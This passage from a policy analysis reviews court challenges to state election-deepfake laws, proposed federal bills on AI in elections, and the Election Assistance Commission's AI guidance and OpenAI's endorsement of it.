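- It treated speakers differently. Candidates who faked themselves, and broadcasters, could use a disclaimer to avoid the ban, but other people generally could not.
- It let almost anyone sue. Any recipient of a clip could go to court, which created a risk of malicious lawsuits.
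- It was too vague. A fake video of a candidate calling for open borders might please her base and repel other voters, so nobody could reliably say whether it would harm her prospects. The state's own lawyer took no position on whether the law covered the Harris parody.

Mendez also thought California had skipped less restrictive remedies. Existing laws on defamation, privacy and copyright helped some victims, and fact-checking could help others. He said narrower laws might fare better, such as one covering lies about when and where to vote, or one that only candidates who had suffered actual harm could use.

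The injunction stops California from enforcing AB 2839 against the named plaintiffs, but not against anyone else. Mendez had struck down AB 2655 earlier that month (Spoto, 2025, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*). He based that ruling on Section 230, the legal shield for online services.

California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, in September 2025. The arguments the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute describes concern AB 2655. The Washington Legal Foundation's *The Babylon Bee v. Bonta* (2026) also concerns that law and urged the court to uphold the Section 230 ruling. The case page lists nothing after the challengers' brief of March 2026, so the appeal was probably still undecided in December. A decision on Section 230 alone would matter to platforms but do little to settle whether Congress can ban the deepfakes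 themselves.

### Hawaii: the Babylon Bee's challenge

Hawaii's Act 191 made it a crime to distribute deceptive election media in reckless disregard of the risk of harming a candidate or changing how people vote. The Babylon Bee and Dawn O'Brien, a Hawaii resident, challenged it. O'Brien wanted to post AI-made pictures of Governor Josh Green holding signs such as "Satire and parody require labels", but said she would hold back for fear of the law. Judge Shanlyn Park accepted that this self-censorship was enough of an injury to let her sue before the state had punished anyone. Opponents of a federal ban could also sue before anyone is punished, probably naming the FEC, which would enforce the ban, as the defendant.

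Park struck the law down on 30 January 2026, three days before its restrictions were due to resume for the election year, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Like Mendez, she found that the state had a compelling interest but that the law restricted too much speech. The law covered anything made with "digital technology", which it did not define, and the state's lawyer conceded that it applied to a private message seen by one person. She also found the test of "reckless disregard of the risk" too subjective, because it let officials act on their own guesses about political harm.

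Much of the case concerned whether measures less restrictive than a ban would work. The state's expert said deepfakes are realistic, memorable and quick to spread, so corrections come too late. The challengers' expert replied that the same is true of written misinformation, and cited studies in which fact-checking by ordinary users reduced its spread. Both experts thought better media literacy would help people spot fakes. The state's expert objected mainly that teaching it would cost more than a ban, and Park answered that the government may not sacrifice speech for efficiency. She also noted that the legislative record did not show whether lawmakers had considered other options.

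Park gave too little weight to timing. A literacy campaign takes months or years, while a convincing fake released the night before an election leaves almost no time to correct it. But the government has to prove that the alternatives would fail, and Hawaii had not done so. Her injunction permanently bars state officials from enforcing the law. In March 2026, Calvert drew lessons from the case for other lawmakers in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*.

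### Minnesota: two challenges without a ruling on free speech

Minnesota's 2023 law makes it a crime to share certain election deepfakes. Klobuchar described it in 2024 as a ban covering the 90 days before an election. Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator, challenged it in *Kohls v. Ellison*, but the trial court refused to block it while the case went on. The Eighth Circuit upheld that refusal on 9 February 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026), the judges reasoned that Franson had undercut her claim of urgency by waiting 16 months after the law passed to ask for relief.

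The appeals court's ruling left Minnesota's deepfake law in force but did not find it constitutional. MLex's *Minn. legislator, content creator fail to win deepfake law injunction appeal* (2026) described the question before the court as whether the trial judge had abused her discretion, a much easier standard for a state to meet than strict scrutiny. Supporters of the federal bill can say that Minnesota's ban has survived, but they can't cite the ruling as evidence that it passes the constitutional test.

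In a separate case, *X Corp. v. Ellison*, the court paused X's constitutional claims until the Eighth Circuit ruled in the Kohls case, but let its Section 230 claim go ahead (internetcases, *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case*, 2025). That claim failed at an early stage in December 2025 because X had not shown that the law could harm it (Weld, *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*, 2025). FindLaw explained that users who spread deepfakes might face charges under the law, but X was unlikely to act with the reckless disregard it required. A platform might meet the same obstacle if it challenged the deepfake bill, which places no express duties on platforms.

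### Montana: the newest ruling

A third state lost in September 2026, weeks before the midterms, when Judge Susan Watters found that Montana's law probably violated the First Amendment. The law required disclosures on deepfakes in campaign material rather than banning them outright (Ambarian, 2026, *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads*). Watters's order protected a former legislator and a political committee that wanted to use AI-made ads in that year's election (Lutey, 2026, *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*).

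The court seems to have blocked the law partly because of the kind of ad it singled out. MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) described it as a disclaimer rule for negative political ads. Manney (2026), in *Montana Wanted to Stop AI Lies*, a conservative opinion column, also attributed the injunction to concerns about viewpoint discrimination. If so, Montana repeated a mistake that Mendez had identified in California a year earlier, by regulating fakes that attack a candidate but not those that flatter one.

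### How the federal bill compares

The table sets the deepfake bill beside the two state laws that judges struck down in final rulings.

| Feature | Deepfake bill | California's AB 2839 | Hawaii's Act 191 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of mind | Knowing distribution to influence an election or raise money | Knowing distribution with malice | Recklessness about the fake and the risk it creates |
| Harm | None required | Likely harm to a candidate or to confidence in an election | A risk of harming a candidate or changing votes |
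| Time window | None | 120 days before an election, and up to 60 days after it for some content | February to the general election in even-numbered years |
| Satire | Exempt without a label | Exempt only with a label | No separate exemption; a label avoids the ban |
| Who may sue | Federal candidates whom the clip shows or concerns | Officials, candidates and anyone who receives the clip | Officials, people shown, candidates likely to suffer harm and voters' groups |
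| Criminal penalties | None of its own, but the Act's penalties apply above certain spending levels | None; civil lawsuits only | Yes, usually for a petty misdemeanor |
| Platforms | No express duties | No damages against websites; AB 2655 added separate duties | Exempt unless they know of the deception and intend to deceive residents |

The satire exception is the bill's biggest advantage, because it would give a satirist sued under the bill a defense that the California and Hawaii laws did not offer. Satirists brought both cases, and neither court has ruled on a law that lets them publish without a label. Courts would still have to decide what counts as satire, and Park noted that readers and fact-checkers had sometimes taken Babylon Bee stories for real news.

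The bill also doesn't require anyone to predict whether a clip will harm a candidate. This removes the phrase that Mendez found vaguest and makes the ban viewpoint-neutral, since it covers flattering fakes as well as hostile ones. But it also makes the ban less like defamation law, which requires harm. Congress could require actual harm, but candidates would then struggle to get an injunction before election day, because the harm would not yet have happened.

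In practice, enforcement might still favor one viewpoint. Park observed that nobody will sue over a fake that helps them, so even a neutral law tends to punish only attacks. Her point applies more strongly to the federal bill, which lets only the affected candidates sue. The FEC could correct the imbalance by also pursuing flattering fakes, if its commissioners could agree to.

Limiting lawsuits to candidates follows one of Mendez's suggestions, though he meant candidates who had suffered harm. The limit doesn't apply to FEC complaints, which anyone may file. In 2014 the Supreme Court recognized that political opponents could abuse an Ohio law that let anyone complain to a state commission about false campaign statements. A federal appeals court struck the law down two years later. An FEC complaint costs little to file, but answering one can take a small group's time and money even if the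 agency dismisses it.

The bill is clearer than Hawaii's law on state of mind, because it would protect a person who honestly believes a clip is real. That would not be enough to save it, since *Alvarez* protects some deliberate lies too. The requirement of clear and convincing evidence would not be enough either. California's AB 2839 set the same standard of proof, and Mendez did not even discuss it in his opinion.

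Three other features would hurt the bill in court. It applies at all times, although the danger it addresses is greatest in the last days of a campaign and a ban limited to those days would restrict less speech. It covers unpaid posts and private messages, the same breadth that troubled Park. Its news exceptions also give broadcasters and general-interest publications a defense that ordinary citizens lack, and both judges criticized similar distinctions between speakers.

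The bill's focus on AI could help or hurt its chances in court. Its definition is narrower than that of Hawaii's law, which covered any digital alteration, so it leaves out many harmless edits. But a challenger could ask why Congress would ban an AI fake and allow an equally deceptive clip edited by hand. The government would need evidence that AI makes the problem different, perhaps because convincing fakes are now so cheap and quick to produce. The bill contains no findings on this, or on why corrections and existing laws fall short, though the government could draw on committee hearings.

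A court might uphold only part of the ban, for example by leaving it in place for paid advertisements and defamatory fakes but blocking it for unpaid posts. The Supreme Court said in 2024 that a judge hearing a broad free-speech challenge should weigh a law's constitutional uses against its unconstitutional ones. Mendez thought AB 2839 could not be saved because its bias against certain viewpoints affected every use of it. The federal bill's text has no such bias, and it includes a clause meant to preserve the rest of the law if a court strikes down one part.

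As written, the bill would probably lose in a court that followed the California and Hawaii rulings. It fixes several faults in those laws, but both states lost because they failed to show that measures less drastic than a ban would not work, and the bill does not fix that. But those rulings do not bind judges elsewhere. The courts that ruled against California, Hawaii and Montana all sit in the Ninth Circuit and apply its precedents. Neither an appeals court nor the Supreme Court has decided whether a ban on election deepfakes can pass strict scrutiny.

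### Labels as the safer option

Many lawmakers think requiring a label is safer than banning a clip. A label lets the speaker keep talking and gives voters more information. When Klobuchar asked the Senate in July 2024 to pass the companion bill requiring disclaimers on AI-made political ads, she said it stood on "solid Constitutional ground" because the Supreme Court had repeatedly upheld disclosure laws. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), for instance, the court struck down limits on corporate election spending but upheld a rule requiring political ads to disclose who paid for them. The court judged the disclosure rule by a more lenient test than strict scrutiny, asking whether it was substantially related to an important government interest.

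The recent rulings make her confidence look premature. California defended its satire label under the more lenient test, but Mendez refused to apply it. He held that forcing people to add a message to political speech triggers strict scrutiny, and that a label on parody "would kill the joke". California's notice would also have filled the whole screen in many videos. Park also rejected Hawaii's label, which had to stay on screen throughout a video in letters at least as large as any other text. Media made from existing material also had to cite the original. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy described the whole law as a disclaimer requirement in the headline of its post, *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026). Montana's loss also concerned a disclosure rule.

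These labels had unusual faults, though. California and Hawaii required large notices, even on satire, and Montana's rule targeted negative ads. None of the three cases involved a short notice on all paid political ads that use AI deceptively, whether they attack or praise a candidate. Such a rule would look more like the sponsorship notices that the Supreme Court has upheld. Mendez himself criticized California for singling out satire and candidates' own fakes instead of requiring labels on deceptive content generally.

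A label would do less than a ban to stop determined deceivers, who would leave it off, and some viewers would miss it. In a challenge to the deepfake bill, though, the label may matter most as an alternative to the ban. Klobuchar presented the two bills as complementary, but a challenger could cite her disclaimer bill as the less restrictive measure that Congress should have tried first.

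## What the election administrators bill would require

The administrators bill would require the EAC to write voluntary guidelines for election offices on AI and a study of how AI affected the 2024 elections. It would not restrict what anyone says, so it raises none of the free-speech problems above.

### Guidelines first, then a study

Under the text before the U.S. Congress, the EAC would have 60 days from enactment to send the guidelines to Congress and to state and local election offices, and to make them public. It would have to consult the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards and already works with the EAC on its guidelines for voting systems. The AI guidelines would have to address four subjects:

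- The risks and benefits of using AI to run elections. A chatbot can draft a manual for poll workers in minutes, for example, but may get the state's rules wrong.
- The cybersecurity risks AI creates for election offices, such as convincing fake emails that trick staff into revealing passwords.
- AI's effect on the sharing of accurate election information, and how offices should respond. A chatbot that gives voters the wrong polling hours would come under this heading even though nobody meant to deceive them.
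- AI's effect on the spread of disinformation that undermines trust in elections.

The last two subjects include some fakes that the deepfake bill would not cover, such as a clone of a county clerk's voice giving out false polling places. The guidelines could include advice for the real clerk on how to respond.

The study would cover the use and effects of AI in the 2024 federal elections, including how AI-generated information circulated and how election offices used AI. It was due by 31 July 2026. The EAC would then review the guidelines in light of the study and update them "as appropriate", with no deadline.

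This timetable made sense in July 2025, when Klobuchar, Collins and Mark Kelly, a Democrat from Arizona, introduced the bill. If Congress had passed it that autumn, offices could have had guidelines around the new year and a revised version before the midterms. The schedule no longer worked by the time OpenAI endorsed the bill on 27 May 2026. If it had become law that day, the guidelines would have been due on 26 July, 100 days before the election, and the study five days later. The revision might well have come after the vote.

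The bill did not become law before its July deadline for the EAC's study, so Congress would need to set a new date if it enacted the bill now. It could sensibly add the 2026 elections to the study at the same time.

### What the bill leaves out

No election office would have to follow the guidelines, and the bill places no duties on campaigns, platforms, AI companies or makers of voting machines. It authorizes no money for the work and sets no penalty if the EAC misses a deadline. It also provides for only one update to the guidelines, which is a weakness because the technology changes quickly.

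Voluntary federal guidelines can have a large effect if states make them compulsory. The EAC's guidelines for voting systems are voluntary, but most states now require federal certification before they adopt a voting machine, according to *Despite Trump's efforts to kneecap it, a key federal election agency* (Stella, 2026). A state could also write the AI guidelines into its own rules. They would be harder to enforce, because there is no equivalent of the laboratory tests for voting machines that would show whether a county clerk handles chatbots sensibly.

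The study would also be harder than the bill's brief instructions suggest. Finding out how election offices used AI is the easier part, because the EAC already surveys them after every federal election and got responses from all 50 states for 2024. Tracing how AI-made information spread among voters would be harder, because social networks and AI companies hold much of the evidence and the bill gives the EAC no power to demand it.

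### The AI guidance the EAC already had

The U.S. Election Assistance Commission (EAC) had published something on each of the four subjects before OpenAI endorsed the bill. Its most practical document is *AI in Action* (March 2026), a short guide based on the experience of election officials who had tried AI tools. One office had AI draft a year of social media posts. Another used it to assign poll workers to shifts, which means balancing skills, party membership, travel distance and personal feuds. The first schedule was poor, and the staff had to specify which constraints were essential and which were preferences.

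A third office used AI to help forecast turnout. Staff calculated the share of early voters who came on each day of five past primaries, asked the AI to predict figures they already knew, and corrected the model until its predictions matched. They then used it during a primary to estimate turnout from the first day's figures. The guide also reports failures, such as an AI transcript of one meeting that contained inappropriate words nobody had said.

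The guide tells offices to start with low-risk tasks, have a person check every output, and avoid using AI for legal decisions. It also tells them never to enter voters' personal information into AI tools and to disclose AI's role in material for the public. This advice covers much of the bill's first subject.

The EAC web page *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Election Administration* (2025) describes the agency's older AI toolkit, which covers accurate information and disinformation. The toolkit explains the available tools and their strengths and dangers, and includes a handout that offices can adapt to direct voters to official sources. Mellerio's *U.S. Election Assistance Commission expands use of election security funds* reported that the EAC's commissioners voted unanimously on 14 February 2024 to let states spend federal election security grants on countering AI-generated disinformation.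 Senator Amy Klobuchar's office said the decision followed a letter from Klobuchar and Collins about the fake Biden robocalls in New Hampshire.

The guidance on cybersecurity was thinner. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission (2024) issued a two-page security sheet in March 2024, but part of it was advice on posting regularly on social media so that voters know where to find reliable information. On a web page dated December 2025, the EAC says AI tools "do not necessarily introduce new cybersecurity risks" but may let existing threats grow faster. Its main example is phishing, the use of fake messages to steal passwords. This advice is sound but incomplete, because by 2026 AI models could also search software for flaws that nobody had noticed, and an attacker could use them to look for a way into a voter registration database.

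The security advice in *AI in Action* covers what staff may safely type into a chatbot, and it tells them never to enter internal security procedures or plans. An office that followed this strictly might struggle to use AI to defend its own systems, since a tool that looks for weaknesses usually needs details of how a system works. New guidelines could explain when such use is safe and with what kind of account.

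Election offices already had help with the everyday use of AI from the EAC and others, and the R Street Institute's *AI and Elections* also points them to a clinic at Arizona State University. The bill's guidelines would therefore add most on cybersecurity. The study would also be useful, because the EAC's AI page lists no review of AI in the 2024 elections.

### Staff, money and missing commissioners

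The EAC would have to do the work with a shrinking staff. According to the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Congressional Budget Justification Report* (2026), the agency's budget fell from $27.72 million in the 2025 fiscal year to $23.86 million in 2026, and its full-time posts fell from 83 to 68. The president requested the same amount for 2027. NIST receives $1.5 million of the 2026 budget for its work on elections, and the president's request would cut that to $1.25 million.

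The priorities in the agency's 2027 budget request do not include AI guidance. The entry on emerging topics mentions voter lists, the election workforce and security testing. House Republicans proposed cutting the agency's overall budget by almost 30% for 2027, according to Steny Hoyer, a senior House Democrat quoted by News From The States. That was an early step, and the Senate could still change it.

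The EAC could probably still afford to produce a set of guidelines. It produced more than 20 new resources for election officials in fiscal year 2025, and its March 2026 guide drew on research by the National Conference of State Legislatures, which also convened the officials who took part. The EAC has had a chief AI officer since June 2025, according to the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), though that job mainly concerns the agency's own use of AI. The study would strain the budget more, especially if the EAC had to pay outside researchers to examine what voters saw.

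In the summer of 2026, the lack of commissioners was a bigger obstacle than money. The EAC has four seats, and the law that created it requires three votes for any action the law authorizes. One commissioner, Donald Palmer, resigned on 30 April, so on the day of OpenAI's endorsement the remaining three could act only if they all agreed. On 9 July the White House dismissed two of them and allowed the third to resign, as the Congressional Research Service's *Commission Without Commissioners* (2026) explains. If the bill had become law on 27 May, the commissioners would have had 43 days to approve the guidelines before they left office, and the agency would have had no commissioners on either July deadline.

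The staff may not have been able to issue the guidelines alone. An overview of operations that the EAC released in August lets them continue tasks that existing policies delegate to them, the Congressional Research Service (2026) reported in a later update. But they cannot adopt new policies or revise old ones, according to Democracy Docket's *Federal voting commission says it can’t change rules after Trump sacked leadership*.

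The EAC's annual report lists every vote its commissioners took from October 2024 to mid-November 2025. They voted on research reports about election workers, security grants and voter lists, but not on the agency's practical guides. Staff could therefore probably have published another informal guide to AI without a vote. A formal report ordered by Congress looks more like the documents that went to a vote. Someone could argue that the three-vote rule would not apply, because the bill does not amend the law containing it, but a cautious agency would probably have waited for new commissioners.

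Stella found in October that most of the EAC's staff remained and were still certifying voting systems, paying out grants and training officials. Once the president and Senate fill the seats, AI guidelines should be easier to approve than more partisan business. No more than two commissioners may belong to the same party, so every action needs support from both sides. In 2025 the commissioners split 2–2 over proof of citizenship for voter registration but approved all the research reports unanimously.

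### OpenAI's reason and its own products

The bill's sponsors and OpenAI supported it for different reasons. In *Klobuchar, Collins & Kelly Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Provide AI Guidelines*, a 2025 press release from her office, Klobuchar began with the use of AI to spread disinformation about voting. The release also noted that a Senate committee had unanimously approved an earlier version (the vote was 11–0). OpenAI gave only one reason why the guidelines had become especially important, the "increased cyber capabilities of frontier models" (the most advanced AI models).

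An AI model that can find a flaw in a program can help the program's developer fix it or help an intruder exploit it. Besides voting machines, election offices run software such as registration databases, electronic poll books and websites that report results, and many have few technical staff. They also get less federal help than they used to. Palmer told Congress in May 2026 that the EAC had expanded some services because the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the main federal agency for protecting these systems, was doing less on elections.

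OpenAI also sells tools for this problem. In its May plan, it said it had offered two of them to voting-system manufacturers registered with the EAC. Codex Security looks for flaws in a developer's code, checks that they are real and helps fix them. Trusted Access for Cyber gives vetted people access to advanced models for defensive work. OpenAI was also contacting the national associations of state election officials to make states aware of its tools. By 20 October, the company said, it had offered the manufacturers and state election authorities free special access to its models for cyber defense through Daybreak, its program for cyber defenders. It said it was also working with other election vendors.

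The free offer named state authorities but not the county and city offices that do much of the work of running elections. Those offices could turn to two broader programs. On 3 September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) committed $1 billion in subsidized access, training and support for organizations with limited security budgets, including local governments. A week later, OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) offered every verified government body in the country half-price use of Daybreak Blue, which supports common defensive work. Daybreak Red, which gives approved users specialized models for more sensitive tasks such as testing whether an attack would succeed, stayed at full commercial price.

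The public could gain a lot from such tools. Days before the midterms, *Cybersecurity experts are using AI to help secure election infrastructure* (McLaughlin, 2026) reported that security specialists had used AI to find a flaw in the logistics software of an independent agency that provides election information. Defenders who find such a flaw first can repair it before anyone uses it to disrupt a vote. Free access matters most to offices that cannot afford to hire specialists. Access alone does not repair flaws, however, and changes to a certified voting system go through the EAC, which approved 27 in the 2025 fiscal year.

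OpenAI would also gain. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* pointed out that the $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products, which the company wants customers to use within six months. An office that builds its security checks around Daybreak while it is subsidized may keep paying for it afterward. Federal guidelines that warned of AI-assisted attacks and recommended AI-assisted defense would bring more customers to every company selling such tools, and complying with them would cost OpenAI nothing.

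The bill does not favor OpenAI over its competitors. It names no product, gives AI companies no role in writing the guidelines, and lets the EAC tell offices that a particular use of AI is too risky. The EAC's existing guide recommends using paid workplace accounts for sensitive work, which helps the AI industry in general, and comparing the answers of several AI tools, which makes it harder for one company to dominate. OpenAI had a commercial reason to support the bill, but election offices needed better advice on AI and cybersecurity regardless.

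## Other federal bills and the state laws on election deepfakes

OpenAI named two bills in its plan, and within two months of the endorsement, members of Congress had introduced four more that deal with AI in elections in other ways. One would require labels on political ads, another would ban AI-made lies about how to vote, a third would widen an old rule against impersonating campaigns, and the fourth would make AI companies label what their products generate. About 30 states have also passed laws on election deepfakes, and most of those laws require labels instead of the kind of ban OpenAI endorsed.

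### The existing rule against impersonating a campaign

Section 30124, part of the Federal Election Campaign Act, long predates generative AI. It bars candidates and their agents from fraudulently claiming to speak or act for another candidate or party on a matter that damages that candidate or party. A separate clause applies to everyone, but only when they pose as a campaign or party to raise money.

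In July 2023 Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, asked the FEC for a regulation clarifying that this section covers deliberately deceptive AI content. The agency received more than 2,000 comments. On 19 September 2024 the commissioners decided against a new regulation, according to the FEC's *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024). They instead issued an interpretive rule, an agency's statement of how it reads the law it already enforces.

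That rule, the FEC's *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority* (2024), describes the section as "technology neutral". The section covers fraudulent claims to act for another candidate, whether they are made with AI, a forged signature or an altered document. The agency added that its interpretation does not bind the commission or the public and creates no rights or duties. Commissioners voted 5–1, with the Democrat Ellen Weintraub opposed, as Bloomberg Law's *AI-Created Political Ad Use Limited by Decades-Old Law, FEC Says* (2024) reported.

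The interpretation left large gaps. A House candidate's staff are probably breaking the law if they send voters a recording of a rival's cloned voice that seems to come from the rival's office. If they instead use the cloned voice in a television ad that names their own campaign as the sponsor, they are lying about the rival but arguably not claiming to speak for the rival. A super PAC or a volunteer acting independently of any candidate could do either without violating the first prohibition, because it applies only to candidates and their agents.

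Public Citizen thought the section fitted deepfakes well and wanted the FEC to say so in a binding regulation. In the group's *FEC's Spineless 'Compromise' Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable*, co-president Robert Weissman accused the agency of preparing to "punt on a simple request". Commissioners Lindenbaum and Broussard voted for the rule but called it "a small piece of the puzzle" in *Statement of Commissioners Dara Lindenbaum and Shana M. Broussard on Interpretive Rule* (2024). They hoped that Congress would pass the broader bills that the Senate Rules Committee had approved that year, including the deepfake bill.

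### Widening the old rule: the AI Ads Act

Senator Adam Schiff and Representative Ro Khanna, both California Democrats, want to close some of those gaps. The U.S. Senate's *AI Ads Act* (2026) would extend the first prohibition from candidates and their agents to any person, and would drop the requirement that the matter be damaging. It would also forbid people to pose as political committees and organizations, real or fictitious. Finally, it would write into law the FEC's reading that misrepresentation can include using AI-made content.

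A super PAC that sent voters messages in a candidate's cloned voice, pretending to be her campaign, would then break the law even if the messages flattered her. It is less clear whether someone like Tom Decker, the hypothetical blogger who posted a cloned recording of Ruth Alvarez as if it were a leak, would break it too. The section would still apply only to people who misrepresent themselves, or a group they control, as acting for someone else, and Decker never said he spoke for Alvarez. Her lawyers could argue that he implied it by using her cloned voice, and the new phrase about AI would support their argument. The deepfake bill would cover his post much more clearly.

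Schiff's bill has no exceptions for satire or journalism. Such exceptions are less necessary than in the deepfake bill, because the word "fraudulently" would exclude most jokes and honest news reports. The bill also gives candidates no new right to sue, so enforcement would depend mainly on the FEC.

### Labels on political ads: the AI Transparency in Elections Act

Joe Morelle of New York, the top Democrat on the House Administration Committee, introduced the *AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2026* (2026) in the U.S. House on 23 July with four other Democrats. The bill revives the disclaimer bill that Klobuchar asked the Senate to pass in July 2024. That version had a Republican co-sponsor, Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, according to her office's *Murkowski, Klobuchar Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Require Transparency in Political Ads* (2024).

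According to the bill-tracking service PRIA's *AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2026*, the new bill would apply to ads that urge people to vote for or against a candidate, ask for contributions, or mention a candidate at any time from 120 days before the primary to the general election. These ads would have to carry a notice if AI substantially generated or materially altered their images, audio or video. An audio notice would have to last at least four seconds, and a video with sound would need both written and spoken notices. The FEC could fine violators up to $50,000 for each ad.

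The label bill would cover some material that the deepfake bill would not. For example, an ad with no real person in it might use AI to show a shuttered factory that never existed. The deepfake bill would not apply, but the ad would probably need a label. The label bill governs only paid communications, however, so Decker could post his recording for free without a label.

The bill's effect would depend heavily on what "substantially" means. FedScoop reported that the 2024 version left the FEC to set the criteria. According to PRIA's summary, the new bill would give the agency a similar task, with a 90-day deadline. Without a quorum, the FEC could not have written those rules in time for the midterms.

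### Lies about voting: the FAIR Elections Act

The Democratic senators Jeff Merkley of Oregon and Alex Padilla of California lead a bill about a different danger, which is that AI-made falsehoods might keep people from voting. The U.S. Senate's *Fraudulent Artificial Intelligence Regulations (FAIR) Elections Act of 2026* would ban two kinds of AI content:

- False information about when, where or how to vote, or about who is eligible. The person distributing it would have to know it was false and intend to stop someone from voting.
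- False depictions of election officials, a term that includes poll workers, volunteers and authorized observers. The distributor would have to know the depiction was false and intend either to harass an official or to deter someone from voting.

The bill covers text as well as images, audio and video, so it would apply to a chatbot-written message giving the wrong election date. It would also cover a deepfake of a county clerk announcing that polling stations had moved, if the sender meant to keep people from voting. The deepfake bill would not cover that announcement. In the California case, Judge Mendez suggested that a law limited to such lies might fare better.

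Biometric Update's *US senators propose curbs on AI generated election deception* compared the bill with the fake Biden robocalls in New Hampshire. Lingo, a telecom company, later agreed to pay $1 million to settle with federal communications regulators over the calls, which urged people to save their vote for November. Because Biden was not an election official, prosecutors would have to persuade a court that this message was false information about eligibility or voting procedure. They could argue it implied that people who voted in the primary could not vote in the general election.

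The FAIR Elections Act would be harder to apply to fake evidence of fraud. Powers Gardner and Cleland (2026) wrote in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology* that election officials now worry more about such evidence than about fake candidate ads. They cited a report from Los Angeles County's registrar that people had used AI to manipulate public footage of ballot counting during California's June primary. The bill could apply if such footage falsely showed an official, but someone who wanted only to discredit the result might have neither of the intentions it requires.

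Only the US Attorney General could sue under these bans, and the suit could seek a court order but not damages for the people in the fake. A court order could come quickly if the Justice Department took up the case, but a targeted poll worker could not force it to. On 11 June, the US Senate sent the bill to its Rules Committee, which already had the two bills OpenAI endorsed. The rest of the bill would restrict how states remove people from voter rolls and how the federal government uses its databases to check eligibility. Those provisions are more contentious than a ban on fake polling hours, and all five sponsors are Democrats.

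### Duties for AI companies: the AI Labeling Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI Labeling Act of 2026* would affect OpenAI more than any of the other bills, though it is not an election law. Democrats Brian Schatz and Mark Warner and Republican John Curtis introduced it on 24 June, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee. It would require companies that provide generative AI to put a visible label on the content it covers, including images, audio and video. They would also have to embed a machine-readable record of which system made the content and when, and make sure people had a tool to detect it.

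Large platforms would have to display a notice on content carrying such a record and could not remove the record. They would also have to make a good-faith effort to combat the "liar's dividend", the advantage dishonest people gain from being able to dismiss a genuine recording as AI-made. For example, a politician caught on tape taking a bribe might claim the tape was a deepfake.

The Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, would enforce these duties. The bill would also make it illegal, under certain conditions, to falsify labels or sell tools for removing them. Federal and state attorneys general could sue over violations of this ban for damages of up to $25,000 each, as could AI companies and platforms harmed by them.

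OpenAI's provenance tools already do part of what the bill would require. The bill would go further by making a visible label compulsory, and it would impose the same duties on competitors that do less. It is much closer to what people usually mean by "transparency legislation" than either bill in OpenAI's plan.

The table compares the four bills with the deepfake bill, one of the two that OpenAI endorsed.

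| Bill | What it covers | Ban or label | Who carries the duty | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake bill (S. 1213) | Deceptive AI media of federal candidates, or in paid communications about them | Ban | Anyone who distributes the media | Candidates and the FEC |
| AI Ads Act (S. 5135 and H.R. 9985) | Fraudulently posing as a candidate, party or political group | Ban | Anyone | The FEC |
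| AI Transparency in Elections Act (H.R. 9922) | Political ads with substantially AI-made images, audio or video | Label | Whoever pays for the ad | The FEC |
| FAIR Elections Act (S. 4774) | False AI content about voting, and AI fakes of election officials | Ban | Anyone who distributes it with the required intent | The Attorney General |
| AI Labeling Act (S. 4915) | AI-made content, political or not | Label | AI companies and large platforms | The Federal Trade Commission; attorneys general and affected companies for tampering |

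The Justice Department could also bring criminal cases under the bills that amend the Federal Election Campaign Act, if a violation met the Act's conditions.

### Whether OpenAI has backed any of the four

None of the current versions existed on 27 May, so OpenAI could not have endorsed them then. All four revive earlier bills, though, and Morelle was already promoting a labelling law a week before OpenAI's announcement. He said in Axios' *Democrats eye 2027 crackdown on AI in election ads* (2026) that he had discussed it with "the AI community".

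There is little sign that OpenAI has supported any of them since. Sen. Adam Schiff's office listed campaign-reform and watchdog groups as supporters in *Sen. Schiff, Rep. Khanna Reintroduce Landmark Bill* (2026). Sen. Jeff Merkley's office named Public Citizen, Common Cause and the Lawyers' Committee in *Merkley, Padilla Lead Effort to Fight Back Against Voter Suppression*. The labelling bill's 15 endorsers, listed by Sen. Mark Warner's office in *Warner, Schatz, Curtis Introduce Bipartisan Legislation To Provide More Transparency* (2026), are mostly consumer groups, unions and associations of writers, musicians and actors. OpenAI is on none of these lists, and its October update to the election plan added no endorsement.

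OpenAI's absence from these lists is weak evidence of opposition. Sponsors usually publish such lists when they introduce a bill, a company may decide later, and no other AI company appears on the three lists. But OpenAI and other technology companies did support the deepfake bill, which would require nothing of AI developers.

### Thirty-one states, mostly with labels

The National Conference of State Legislatures, the legislatures' own association, has the best count of state laws. It found election deepfake laws in 31 states in June 2026, before the ruling against Montana's law, according to Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026), an article by a policy scholar at the University of Denver. Powers Gardner and Cleland gave the same figure on election day. Curi and Deehan (2026), in *As states ban political deepfakes, Mass. lawmakers lag behind*,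 counted 29 in August, perhaps because they used a different definition. Massachusetts was not among them, because its Senate had not acted on bills from the House.

California and Texas passed the earliest of these laws in 2019, and most of the other states followed in 2024 or later. Of the 31 states with such laws, 28 require a disclosure. Only Maryland, Minnesota and Texas prohibit certain election deepfakes even when they carry a warning. The deepfake bill in Congress would take the same approach as those three states.

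Louisiana's labelling law, which is typical, requires warnings on certain campaign ads that falsely depict candidates and on campaign calls that use artificial versions of public figures' voices. A campaign there can run a fabricated ad if it carries the warning. In Maryland, an ad covered by the state's ban would be illegal even with a warning.

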